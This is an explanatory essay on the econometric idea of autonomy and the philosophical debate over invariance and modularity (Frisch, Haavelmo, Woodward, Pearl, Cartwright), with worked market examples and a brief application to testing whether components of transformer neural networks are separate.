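# Autonomy and invariance as a test for separate components in neural networks

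## What is an autonomous relation?

In econometrics, autonomy is the degree to which a relation between variables keeps holding when other relations in the same system change. The Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s to work out which equations fitted to economic data would still be useful after a change in policy or in people's habits. The philosopher James Woodward later made a closely related notion, invariance, central to his account of causation. An artificial neural network is also a system of equations, a large set of simple ones whose constants come from training on data. Researchers who look inside a network often describe it as an assembly of parts with separate jobs. These parts are separate in the economists' sense to the degree that each keeps working the same way when the others change.

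### A market with two equations

Take a market for apples. Let p be the price, q the quantity sold in a week and y the income of the buyers, all in convenient units. Buyers follow the demand equation

q = 10 + y − p,

so they buy more when their income rises and less when the price does. Sellers follow the supply equation

q = 2 + p.

The market settles at the price where the two quantities agree. Setting 10 + y − p equal to 2 + p gives 2p = 8 + y, and therefore

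p = 4 + y/2.

Putting this price back into either equation gives q = 6 + y/2. At an income of 4, for example, the price is 6 and buyers take 8 units.

The price relation, p = 4 + y/2, is true of this market. Somebody with years of records on incomes and prices would find that it always held and could forecast with it. Suppose better storage lets the sellers respond more strongly to the price, so that supply becomes q = 2 + 3p, while the buyers stay the same. Setting 10 + y − p equal to 2 + 3p gives 4p = 8 + y, so the price relation becomes p = 2 + y/4. At an income of 4, the price is now 3, but the old price relation would forecast 6. The demand equation still gives the right quantity, 10 + 4 − 3 = 11, which is also what the sellers offer at that price.

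The demand and supply equations are structural relations. A structural relation is an equation for how other variables produce one variable, and economists mean it to hold under interventions as well as in observed data. An intervention sets a variable, or replaces one relation, and affects the rest of the system only through that change. The better storage is an intervention on supply. It would not be one if the sellers had also run an advertising campaign that made people fonder of apples, because the demand equation would have changed too, and we could not learn from its failure whether it can survive a change in supply.

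Interventions that set a variable work in much the same way. Suppose the state takes over the orchards and sells as much as people want at a price of 5. This replaces the supply equation with p = 5. At an income of 4, the demand equation still correctly gives sales of 9 units, but the price relation gives a price of 6 when the actual price is 5.

So the demand equation is autonomous with respect to changes in supply, and the price relation is not. Both were exact before the sellers changed, so the difference is not one of accuracy. It is not one of algebra either, because the pair "p = 4 + y/2 and q = 6 + y/2" has the same solutions as the demand and supply equations. Either pair describes the market completely as long as the market stays as it is.

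### Frisch and the planes that cross in a line

Frisch had worried about this gap between equations and records since at least 1930. In a letter that year to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, described in *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach* (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, 2011), he proposed to treat an economy as a set of structural relations, with as many relations as variables and separate constants in each. He saw at once that if the relations hold exactly, the system has one solution, so the statistician has only one observation, which isn't enough to recover the constants. The same problem arises in the apple market if income never changes. If income stays at 4, every week has a price of 6 and sales of 8, and infinitely many demand curves pass through that point.

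Letting income vary helps less than one might hope. Frisch explained why in his book *Confluence Analysis* of 1934. Three variables that satisfy two linear relations must lie in two planes at once, so the observations cluster along the line where the planes cross, and other planes through that line fit them equally well. The apple market has three variables and two planes. Here is another plane through the same line:

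q = 14 + 3y/2 − 2p.

This equation is one and a half times the demand equation minus half the supply equation. It fits every week on record in the original market, and it resembles a demand equation because sales rise with income and fall with price. After the change in supply, however, it gives sales of 14 at an income of 4 and a price of 3, while buyers take 11. Real data contain errors that push the points slightly off the line, so a statistical procedure will pick one plane or another. Frisch dismissed the result as "fictitious determinateness created by random errors" (quoted in Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer). He thought that help had to come from information outside the data. In this market, for example, anyone who knows that sellers pay no attention to buyers' incomes can find the supply equation among the many planes.

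Frisch introduced the term "autonomy" around 1930, according to Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, and Haavelmo later took it from a memorandum that Frisch wrote in 1938. The memorandum was Frisch's contribution to a meeting of economists at Cambridge that July, and a 1995 collection printed it as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. The economists met to discuss Jan Tinbergen's work for the League of Nations. Tinbergen had fitted a system of equations to business-cycle statistics, and one of his volumes had "A Statistical Test of Business Cycle Theories" in its title. Frisch (1938) praises the work as perhaps the most important single step in business-cycle analysis for years, but denies that it tests any theory. He complains that Tinbergen more or less takes it for granted that the fitted relations are of the same nature as the relations in the theories,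 and hardly mentions how the two connect.

In the apple example, the complaint applies to a statistician who fits the blended equation above to test a theory of how buyers respond to price. The equation fits perfectly, but the fit neither confirms nor refutes the theory, because the coefficient of −2 on price doesn't describe anyone's behaviour.

### Haavelmo: the throttle and the degrees of autonomy

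Haavelmo, who had been Frisch's student and assistant in Oslo, worked out his own treatment of autonomy in the United States. He circulated it from Harvard in 1941 and published it as *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, a supplement to the journal *Econometrica* (Haavelmo, 1944). He credits the term and many of the ideas in the section on autonomy to Frisch's 1938 memorandum.

Practising economists knew that they would take a theory with many variables to the data, find that a simpler equation with fewer variables fitted well, and then see that equation fail on the next set of data. Haavelmo asks why anyone should keep the complicated theory if the simple equation fits, and he considers an extreme case. Suppose the full theory of general equilibrium, in which every price and quantity depends on every other, were a true picture of an economy at rest. Each quantity would then equal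 a constant, so one could record the constants and discard the theory. He answers that each relation in the theory, taken alone, allows far more possibilities than ever occur, and a single outcome emerges only because all the relations hold together. Someone who kept only the constants could not work out the new outcome if one of the relations changed.

Haavelmo illustrated autonomy with a car. If you drive a car on a flat, dry road, you can establish a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. That relation may be all you need to drive at a given speed, but Haavelmo would not recommend it to someone who wants to understand cars, because it doesn't explain the inner mechanism and may fail as soon as any working part is altered or out of order. It has very little autonomy because it holds only while a great many other relations hold, some of them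 temporary. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are highly autonomous with respect to the car because they describe how some parts work regardless of what happens in other parts.

Haavelmo defines autonomy using a class Ω of structures, where a structure is a complete system of relations. Ω is wide enough that at least one of its structures would approximately describe the economy in any situation that could practically arise. Haavelmo assigns each subclass of Ω a non-negative "size". The only requirements are that a subclass is never smaller than any subclass it contains and that Ω itself has a positive size. For a relation A, ω(A) is the subclass of all structures in which A holds. A is autonomous with respect to ω(A), and it is more autonomous the larger ω(A) is compared with Ω.

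A small Ω for the apple market shows how this works. Let buyers have two possible demand equations and sellers two possible supply equations.

| Structure | Demand | Supply | Resulting price relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q = 10 + y − p | q = 2 + p | p = 4 + y/2 |
| 2 | q = 10 + y − p | q = 2 + 3p | p = 2 + y/4 |
| 3 | q = 12 + y − p | q = 2 + p | p = 5 + y/2 |
| 4 | q = 12 + y − p | q = 2 + 3p | p = 5/2 + y/4 |

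If every structure counts equally, the original demand equation holds in half of Ω and the original price relation in a quarter. Haavelmo, following Frisch, calls a relation "confluent" if it comes from combining two or more others, as the price relation does. He writes that a confluent relation usually has a lower degree of autonomy than the relations it combines, and never a higher one.

That "never" needs a qualification. Suppose we add a fifth structure, in which supply is q = 2 + p and buyers follow q = 14 + 3y/2 − 2p. The price is again 4 + y/2. The original price relation still holds although the original demand equation no longer does, because the changes in buyers' responses to income and price happen to offset each other. If Ω contained enough such coincidences, the price relation would be more autonomous than the demand equation. Haavelmo's claim is guaranteed only if a confluent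 relation counts as holding just in those structures where all of its parent relations hold, which is how he counts in his own worked example.

A more serious limit, which Haavelmo states himself, is that autonomy is a "highly relative" concept. If we keep only structures 1 and 3 in the table, so that supply never changes, the original demand equation holds in one structure out of two, as often as the price relation. It is then no more autonomous than the price relation, though the equation itself is the same. The definition also leaves the researcher to decide what belongs in Ω and how to measure it; Haavelmo suggests "importance" or "credibility" as other readings of "size". Any system of relations may also follow from a more basic one. The demand equation presumably depends on people's tastes and the price of pears, and would no longer hold if these changed. Haavelmo gives no procedure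 for constructing autonomous relations and concludes that doing so is an art, a matter of intuition and factual knowledge.

He also distinguishes autonomy from persistence. A relation is persistent if it has held so far, whereas its autonomy depends on how well it would hold under hypothetical changes, including ones that have never happened. The throttle relation can persist for years if a careful driver stays on flat roads. Conversely, a relation that would survive nearly any change may fail tomorrow if the one change that upsets it occurs. Autonomy and persistence go together only when economists have found relations that withstand the changes most likely to happen.

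How badly a persistent relation can mislead comes out in his longest example, a simplified version of Knut Wicksell's theory of interest and prices. Write r for the banks' rate of interest and n for the "normal" rate, at which the savings that people deposit equal the investment that firms finance with loans. The excess of investment over saving, E, falls as the banks raise their rate above the normal one, and the price level P rises in proportion to the excess:

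E = −h(r − n), and dP/dt = kE, with h and k positive.

Together these give dP/dt = −kh(r − n), so a bank rate above the normal rate makes prices fall. Now suppose that for some years the banks follow a habit. Whenever lending outruns deposits they start to raise their rate, in order to protect their reserves, so that dr/dt = cE with c positive. Combining the habit with the second equation yields

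dP/dt = (k/c) × dr/dt.

In the records of those years, prices rise whenever the interest rate rises. An official who took this for the effect of interest policy would expect higher rates to push prices up, but the theory implies that a rate set above the normal one pushes them down. The relation holds only while the banks keep their habit, and a new interest policy is a departure from that habit. Haavelmo adds that the official could not have used a formal method to decide which equation to use. A model with other assumptions could lead to the opposite choice, so the official has to judge which relation would in fact stay stable.

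### Koopmans's version and Lucas's critique

Tjalling Koopmans used "autonomy" somewhat differently. He was a leading member of the Cowles Commission, the American research group that took up Haavelmo's methods. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records a discussion between him and the Swedish statistician Herman Wold in which the difference came up. Wold takes Frisch's original concept to refer to a feature of an economy, such as a parameter, that remains invariant when other things change. He understands Koopmans to call a relation autonomous if it can be taken out of one model and inserted in another specified model.

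To apply Koopmans's test to the apples, we move the demand equation from the competitive market into a model with a single seller, who has no costs and sets the price to earn the most. Revenue is p(10 + y − p), which is greatest at p = 5 + y/2. At an income of 4, the seller charges 7 and sells 7 units. The second model uses the demand equation unchanged and could not work without it.

Wold's reply sets a condition on such transplants when a system's variables determine one another. The receiving model must include the current variables that the system determines and the relation uses as inputs. A model of rationing by queue cannot take the demand equation, because it has no prices. For some other kinds of system, Wold would require only that the relation, apart from its random error, stay the same after the move. Frisch's test and Koopmans's test agree when the second model differs from the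 first in a single equation, as in the example with better storage. They can disagree when a relation holds up well in its own surroundings but depends on something that another model lacks.

According to Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, Jacob Marschak took up the idea in a Cowles Commission volume of 1953, but economists largely neglected it until Robert Lucas published his critique of policy evaluation in 1976; Lucas credited Marschak and did not mention Haavelmo. Lucas argued that people's decisions depend on what they expect a government to do. Equations fitted under one policy therefore have coefficients that reflect those expectations, and when the policy changes, both the expectations and the coefficients change.

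Even the demand equation for apples is open to this. Suppose that apples keep for a while and that cheap weeks have always followed expensive ones. Buyers then cut their purchases sharply in an expensive week and wait, so the coefficient of −1 on price includes the effect of this waiting. If the government announces a permanent rise in price, waiting is pointless and the coefficient moves closer to zero. The equation held under a new supply curve but fails under a new pattern of prices over time, which is a different class of changes. Data from before the announcement may not reveal this weakness. Hoover and Juselius point out in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis* that something that matters causally may never have varied in the record, which is then a poor guide to what would follow from changing it.

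The idea of autonomy survived better than its vocabulary. Qin traces how the terms "confluence" and "autonomy" dropped out of the textbooks, and connects this with the textbooks' habit of treating any model supplied by theory as the correct structural model. Every equation in such a model is assumed to be autonomous, so the question of whether it is doesn't arise.

Economists could seldom settle such matters by experiment. In a 1954 passage that Hoover and Juselius quote, Haavelmo tied the notion of a structural relation to an economic structure that one could conceivably reproduce experimentally. But the experiment only had to be conceivable, and most of the time he had to work from what he called passive observation. By contrast, anyone who has a neural network's files can change one equation, leave the others alone, run the network again on the same input and inspect every intermediate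 number.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Its constants, called weights, are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the network is in use. Most research on separate components concerns the transformer, the design used in today's large language models, which read text and predict what comes next.

The smallest unit is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. People also use "activation" more loosely for any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes on the way to its answer.

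A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position it keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and this running vector is the residual stream. The network consists of layers, and each layer typically contains two sorts of components that read the stream and add something to it. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one, takes a weighted mixture of what it finds there, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. An MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that works on each position separately. If x is the stream on entering a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, a common arrangement is

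x′ = x + (sum of the heads' outputs, computed from x), then x″ = x′ + (the MLP's output, computed from x′).

After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Because each component adds its output to the stream, a component in a late layer reads a sum that includes the output of every earlier component. A change to an early head can therefore alter what a late head computes, even when the late head's weights stay the same.

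Heads and neurons are built into the network's architecture, but researchers also describe parts that they have to look for, such as features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and the feature is present to the extent that the activation vector points that way. A network may represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name.

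Most of the evidence about what such parts do comes from two techniques, ablation and patching. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and measures how much the behaviour suffers. In patching, the researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, a researcher can record a model's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then run the model on the same sentence about the Colosseum and overwrite the activation at one chosen place with the recorded one. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that place carried information about which landmark the sentence named.

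Both techniques are interventions in the economists' sense. They hold one variable at a chosen value and leave the network's weights unchanged, much as the state's fixed price of 5 replaced the supply equation without changing how buyers behaved. A drop in performance after an ablation shows that the component contributed to performance. The researcher also has to measure the remaining components to find out whether they behaved as before.

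Suppose a researcher watches one attention head over thousands of ordinary texts and finds that it always copies a name from earlier in the sentence. This regularity might survive changes elsewhere in the network, as the demand equation survived the change in sellers, or it might fail as the price relation did, even though that relation had been just as exact before the change. The same uncertainty applies to the network's other parts.

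## What does the invariance test require, and must causal systems pass it?

A relation can survive one kind of change and fail under another, so anyone who tests its invariance has to name the change. Take two bakeries that watch each other's prices. Each charges its own cost plus half of what the other charges:

p₁ = c₁ + p₂/2 and p₂ = c₂ + p₁/2.

With costs of 3 and 6, the prices settle at 8 and 10. Suppose the town fixes the first bakery's price at 10. The second bakery should now charge 6 + 5 = 11 under its rule. If it does, the rule has held while the town set one of its inputs. Suppose instead that the first bakery's costs rise. The second bakery's rule doesn't contain c₁, so it should still hold, although both bakeries' prices go up. Or the first bakery might replace its own rule and add the whole of the second bakery's price to its costs, while the second bakery keeps its rule.

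For a system with n variables, the general form is

xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), for i = 1, …, n.

Here paᵢ stands for the variables in the system that directly cause xᵢ, and uᵢ for everything else that affects it. The changes at the bakeries correspond to three requirements:

- Level invariance: if an intervention sets paᵢ to values a within some range, then xᵢ = fᵢ(a, uᵢ).
- Outside invariance: if an intervention sets a variable that is neither xᵢ nor one of its direct causes, then xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ) still holds.
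- Modularity: for each j, it is possible to replace fⱼ with a different function while every other fᵢ stays as it was.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward coined the term "level invariance"; "outside invariance" is just a convenient label. Haavelmo's measure of autonomy did not distinguish between level invariance, outside invariance and modularity, since it counted every structure in which a relation holds. The first two are conditional claims about what happens if somebody sets a variable. Modularity is a different kind of claim, about what is possible. A system in which nobody could ever change one relation alone would fail it, even if every relation held under every setting of the variables.

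### What counts as an intervention

Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that a good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if the conditions had been different. He counts only differences that would follow from an intervention on those conditions, which is why a barometer reading doesn't explain a storm. In a sense, the storm would have been less likely if the reading had been higher, but both depend on air pressure, so pushing the needle up wouldn't prevent the storm.

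He lists conditions that a process I should meet to be an intervention on X for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y:

1. I changes X, and the change in X is entirely due to I.
2. I affects Y only through X. It doesn't act on Y directly or alter Y's other causes, except those that lie on the path through X, and it doesn't change how the other causes act on Y. The same goes for whatever causes I.
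3. I is not correlated with Y's other causes.

The second condition rules out side effects like those of the apple sellers' advertising campaign. The third rules out coincidences. If the town happened to fix prices only in weeks when the second bakery's flour was expensive, we would mistakenly attribute the effect of the expensive flour to the order.

A natural process with the right causal history also counts as an intervention, even if no human is involved. The conditions for an intervention are themselves causal, so Woodward can't use them to define causation in non-causal terms. He denies that they are circular in a damaging way, because checking them requires knowing about I and Y's other causes, but not already knowing whether X causes Y.

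Under the second condition, an order that fixed the first bakery's costs and also made the second bakery rewrite its rule would not be an intervention with respect to the second bakery's price. Outside invariance is therefore close to true by definition, and the substantial claim is that interventions meeting this condition exist.

Level invariance requires more. Woodward's example of a generalisation that fails it is that all the coins in my pocket are dimes. This would still hold if the weather changed, as almost any generalisation would. But to be invariant in his sense, it would have to hold under an intervention on its own condition, which here means putting a coin in my pocket. It fails because putting a penny in my pocket doesn't turn the penny into a dime.

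The requirement needs a range because hardly any relation holds without limit. Woodward considers an equation for the height of a plant,

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + u,

and supposes that it holds under modest changes in both amounts. It will not hold if we drown the plant or heat it to 1,000°C. He thinks we can still use the equation to explain heights within its range, even if we can't say exactly where the range ends. Coulomb's law, which relates electric charge to force, also breaks down at very small distances, where quantum effects matter. Woodward takes the difference between the law and the plant equation to be one of degree. He compares two relations by their ranges only where one range contains the other, which avoids Haavelmo's trouble over how to measure a class of structures.

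### Why expect each relation to be separately changeable?

For modularity Woodward gives a separate argument, which begins with systems of equations that fit the same data. If we solve the bakeries' rules for the two prices, we get

p₁ = (4c₁ + 2c₂)/3 and p₂ = (2c₁ + 4c₂)/3.

Like the price relation in the apple market, these solutions hold only until somebody's behaviour changes. If the first bakery starts to add the whole of its rival's price, the solutions become p₁ = 2c₁ + 2c₂ and p₂ = c₁ + 2c₂, so one change in behaviour alters all four coefficients. Woodward calls such coefficients entangled. He proposes that a correct causal model should allow each coefficient to change without changing the others, a condition he calls coefficient invariance. He argues that at most one of the models that fit the same observations can satisfy both this condition and invariance under changes in the variables.

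He argues that such a model should exist because each term in a correct equation represents a distinct mechanism. If a₁ describes how water makes the plant grow and a₂ how fertiliser does, it should make sense to interfere with the plant's use of water without changing its use of fertiliser, at least as a hypothetical experiment. He adds that interventions on the effects within a system presuppose something like this. When the town fixes p₁ at 10, the first bakery's rule no longer determines its price, and we can work out the second bakery's response only if the second bakery's rule does not change.

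The argument about mechanisms is weaker than the one about fixed prices because it assumes that a causal equation has one mechanism per term, which a critic may deny. Woodward writes only that one "expects" it, and says in a note that he isn't claiming a real plant would satisfy coefficient invariance. His later statements put modularity into the definition of a mechanism. In *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002), he requires that one could in principle change the behaviour of one part independently of the others. *Making Things Happen* (2003) keeps the idea that in a correct and complete system of equations, one can disrupt any equation by intervening on its left-hand variable without disrupting the rest.

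The computer scientist Judea Pearl built his mathematics of causation on the same operation. To work out what happens if X is set to x, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, list this as the assumption that connects observations with interventions in structural equation models. They call it autonomy and note that others call it modularity. They also note that such models typically assume well-defined interventions on all the variables.

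The requirement can also be stated for probabilities. Suppose rain (r) wets a path (w), and a wet path makes people slip (s). The probability of any combination is P(r) × P(w | r) × P(s | w). If someone hoses the path, rain no longer affects whether it is wet, so the middle factor drops out and leaves P(r) × P(s | w). The standard definition of a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, requires this "truncated product" to give the correct probabilities for every intervention. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl prove in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* that a definition based on modularity is equivalent to the standard one. Their proof makes the requirement easier to check one variable at a time, but it can't show that any given system in the world meets it.

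The philosopher Nancy Cartwright reports that Pearl argued in a seminar in 2000 that causal systems must be modular. He claimed that without modularity, a question such as "what would p₂ have been if p₁ had been 10?" would be ambiguous, because we wouldn't know what else to hold fixed.

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, connect invariance with a statistical principle, the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, learning the variable's own value gives no further information about any other variable except its effects. If we know the air pressure, for instance, a barometer reading doesn't help us forecast storms. Hausman and Woodward hold that nobody can reject the condition without also rejecting the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects.

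In outline, they reason that if the air pressure is held fixed, any remaining movement in the needle comes from causes of its own, such as somebody tapping the glass. These causes work like interventions on the needle. If storms still went along with the needle's movement, tapping the glass would be a way to bring on a storm, and the needle would be a cause of storms after all. This reasoning depends on the needle having causes of its own.

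### Cartwright's toaster and carburettor

In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) argues that not every causal system supplies such causes. Her example is a toaster in which a lever pushes up the rack when the bread is done. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement. But bolts join the two, so the rack has to go wherever the lever goes, and no further cause in the toaster can move only the rack.

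Cartwright considered two versions of modularity. In the first, each effect has its own cause, which can vary while everything else in the system keeps its laws. The toaster is a counterexample to this version. In the second version, which is Pearl's, another system could exist with all the same laws except those for one effect. In 2001 Cartwright wrote that she saw no grounds for assuming that the right alternative systems are always possible, but she did not pursue the point. Cartwright (2004), *Causation*, gives an example, the carburettor, which mixes fuel and air for a petrol engine.

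Fuel reaches the carburettor's chamber by more than one route, and how much each route contributes depends on the shape of the chamber. Engineers want it this way, because building a separate mechanism for every causal connection would waste space and material. A toy version with invented numbers shows the structure. Let x be the effort of the pump and y the fuel it delivers, and let v be the flow of air and z the fuel that the air draws up a tube:

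y = 2s × x and z = 3s × v,

where s describes the shape of the chamber. Cartwright's argument then has these steps:

1. One physical structure, the chamber, can be responsible for several causal relations.
2. Anyone who wants to change one of the relations has to change the structure, and this changes the other relations as well.
3. The relations are causal nonetheless. With s = 1, raising the pump's effort from 1 to 4 raises the fuel it delivers from 2 to 8.
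4. Therefore some causal systems are not modular.

In the toy version, the equation for y is level invariant, and changing the air flow does not alter it. Modularity fails because a new chamber with s = 2 doubles both coefficients, and no chamber doubles only one. A neural network that uses one weight in several computations has a similar structure.

The argument is valid, and engineers can confirm its first step, but the second is open to challenge. Somebody could plug the tube, so that z = 0 whatever the air does, and leave the pump's equation as it was. In Pearl's mathematics that is enough, since he replaces an equation with a constant. But nobody can change the coefficient 3s and keep 2s the same. So the toy carburettor fails Woodward's coefficient invariance and may pass Pearl's test. Whether a real plug would disturb the flow in the rest of the chamber depends on the plug and the chamber,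 and would have to be tested.

Cartwright has another example that a plug can't resolve. A device works only in a vacuum and is sealed so that we can't get through the cover to affect one part without affecting all of them. If modularity were necessary for causation, either nobody could build the device or what happens under the cover would not be causal, however much it resembled causal processes elsewhere. She finds both answers odd. Whether C causes E seems to depend on C and E, but advocates of modularity make it depend on how C itself comes about.

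The third step depends on what we want the word "cause" for. Hausman had argued that people need causal knowledge because they act and don't merely watch, so the possibility of intervention is essential to causation. Cartwright replies that knowledge of a cause can be useful without a clean intervention. Suppose a pill puts 2 units of a drug into a patient's blood, and the patient improves by 13 points on some scale, partly from pleasure at getting treatment. If dummy pills produce an improvement of 3 points, and the two effects add up, we credit the drug with 10 points, or 5 per unit. Nobody has found a way to deliver the drug without affecting the patient's mood, so medical researchers measure the effect of mood and subtract it. Ideally that effect would be zero, but we have to know its value whatever it is.

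This answers the claim that only separately adjustable causes are useful. It doesn't fully remove the link with intervention, because the researcher still has to vary the dummy pills separately to learn the 3 points.

### What Cartwright proved about invariance

Cartwright disputes modularity but accepts level invariance. Her commentary *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (Cartwright 2007, first published in 2002) separates the two theses in Hausman and Woodward's paper. She agrees with them that an equation which stays true under interventions on its independent variables is a causal law, but she objects that they shift between senses of "intervention" and "invariance". She published her own proofs in 2003 in *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*.

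Both theorems cover only deterministic systems with linear equations. They assume that each causal law gives a true functional relation and that causation never runs in a circle, which excludes the two bakeries. They also assume that an effect has only one set of coefficients for a given set of causes. Replacing a cause in a law with that cause's own causes is assumed to give another law, and such substitutions can bring any two laws for the same effect into the same form. The last assumption is that quantities are functionally related only if the causal laws make them so, which excludes lasting coincidences.

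For the first theorem, Cartwright defines a test system for a quantity q. This system sets q to a value Q and drops the laws that determined q, along with any laws that link q's causes to its effects by way of q. It keeps all the other laws of the original system. An equation is invariant in q if it stays true in the test system for every allowed value Q. According to the theorem, a functionally true equation is a correct causal law if and only if it is invariant in all its independent variables, singly and in any combination.

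Let a be the fall in air pressure, b the fall of the barometer needle, and s the strength of the storm, with the laws b = 2a and s = 3a. Then s = 1.5b, which is true in every storm on record. In the test system for b, we set the needle ourselves. If a is 2, the storm has strength 6 wherever we set the needle, so s = 1.5b fails unless we set b to 4. The equation s = 3a passes in its own test system.

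Cartwright notes that one direction of the proof is short: a correct law is invariant because the test system keeps it by definition. The other direction takes an induction over the variables that one might use to derive a false equation. The theorem shows that invariance identifies causal laws if we can check what happens in the test systems. It does not show that we could build or observe a test system, or that one would occur in nature. Cartwright must assume that there is a fact about what would happen in such a system.

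The second theorem doesn't use test systems and keeps the laws fixed. It assumes that each quantity has a cause of its own, which can take any value in its range whatever values the others take. Cartwright calls such systems "epistemically convenient". She found that the toaster lacks such causes. Let the needle's law be b = 2a + u and the storm's be s = 3a + w, where u is the needle's own cause and w is the storm's.

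The equation s = 1.5b − 1.5u + w follows from the laws, so it stays true whatever values the variables take, yet it wrongly lists the needle among the causes of storms. Truth therefore can't serve as the test, and Cartwright instead requires an equation to predict differences correctly. Suppose someone taps the glass so that u rises by 1 while everything else is held fixed. The needle moves by 1, but the storm doesn't change. An equation of the form s = k × b + (other causes) predicts that the storm changes by k, so it is wrong unless k is zero.

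In general, the theorem concerns regression equations, which give weights aₖⱼ for some causes of xₖ and lump the rest together in a remainder that is uncorrelated with the listed ones. Write Δ for the difference that appears when one listed cause's private cause changes by some amount and all other private causes stay put. The equation is causally correct if and only if

Δxₖ = Σⱼ aₖⱼ Δxⱼ

for every such change. Here "causally correct" means that every listed variable is a real cause with the right weight, even though some causes are missing from the list. The systems also need a probability distribution, so that "uncorrelated" has a meaning.

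Cartwright warns that the test is hard to apply. The private causes that must stay fixed include those of variables the investigator left out or doesn't know about. If one of these causes changes along with the tap on the glass, a false equation can pass. Choosing the changes at random makes such a coincidence unlikely but not impossible.

In *Cartwright's Theorem and Procedural Approach to Causality*, Kawalec considers how the first theorem applies when only statistical data are available. Data on two variables may fit either direction of causation, and he argues that a correct equation may then fail to be invariant across all the models that fit. He also finds the assumptions behind the other half of the theorem difficult to check in practice. These problems limit the theorem's use with observational data but don't affect its proof.

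### Replies, and what is still in dispute

Hausman replied to the toaster example that the lever is not the complete cause of the rack's movement, which also depends on the bolts and on nothing being in the way. Even if two effects share the cause we usually mention, they are unlikely to share all these other factors. If someone unscrewed the bolts, the lever would still break the circuit but no longer lift the rack.

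Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes the device a toaster of this design, rather than a cause operating within it, and that without a design no law connects levers with racks. She also asks how likely the bolts are to be loose, and whether this is independent of other faults. The statistical methods built on modularity need answers to such questions, but in a well-made toaster the bolts are never loose.

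The toaster seems to count against the method of private causes, which demands that each effect have a cause of its own, because loosening the bolts abolishes the relation between lever and rack and doesn't set the rack at a chosen height. But it doesn't count against modularity in the sense that each relation can be replaced separately. Loosening the bolts replaces "the rack moves with the lever" with "the rack stays where it is" and leaves the lever's effect on the circuit intact.

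In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) concede that Cartwright's comments expose "gaps and difficulties" in their argument, and they reconstruct it. They define an intervention on X more carefully, as an outside cause that can set X regardless of its other causes and affects other variables only through X. They also dispute one of her counterexamples, a process that only sometimes makes its product and makes a by-product whenever it does. Even when we know the process is running, the by-product is still evidence of the product, which violates the causal Markov condition. Hausman and Woodward doubt that the condition typically fails in such cases. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) add that violations would also conflict with the widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously.

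Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, argues that the conclusion of their reconstruction is substantially weaker than the causal Markov condition, and that the argument is invalid even for that conclusion. He says it fails because they state modularity for pairs of variables and for interventions that cut off all other causes. Restating modularity can repair the argument, but he doubts that the repaired version provides much new insight.

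Woodward has since moved towards Cartwright on the main point. In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward treat modularity as a feature that many systems have and that makes them easier to investigate. They say it comes in degrees and find it implausible that every system must have a modular description. For example, a pair of coupled springs is modular to the degree that someone can change the stiffness of one spring, such as by heating it, without changing the other. If some of the heat reaches the second spring and softens it slightly, the pair is a little less modular, though both springs still pull.

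Part of the remaining disagreement is over the word "possible". Woodward allows experiments that nobody could carry out, including physically impossible ones, so he can say that one part of the sealed device could have behaved differently while the others stayed the same. Cartwright's objection to make-believe toasters applies here too. To work out what would happen if the attachment varied, we would already need to know the causal connections, so the imagined experiment would test nothing. A strict reading of "possible" gives modularity content but allows counterexamples, which a loose reading prevents while making modularity hard to check.

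The two sides also differ about systems in which modularity fails badly. Cartwright thinks these systems contain causal relations like any others. Weinberger and colleagues mention a hypothetical gene network in which intervening on any one gene changes the causal relations throughout. They think it is an open question whether it would still be useful to talk about "the" causal structure of such a network. Their question is whether one diagram can describe the network both before and after a change, which is not a reason to deny that a gene had an effect while the network was in a given state.

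A system that fails the test of separate replacement may therefore still contain causal relations. In the toy carburettor, level invariance is enough to establish that pumping harder delivers more fuel. The failure does count against describing the two fuel routes as separate mechanisms, since that description implies that the first route could be changed without changing the second. A repair to the first route planned on that assumption would also change how the second works.

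To establish a failure of modularity, an experimenter has to show that a relation between variables changed, not just the variables' values. The philosopher Trey Boone makes a related point about experiments in which biologists disable a gene and find that the organism functions much as before. He argues that this robustness often comes from feedback control and is not a failure of modularity.

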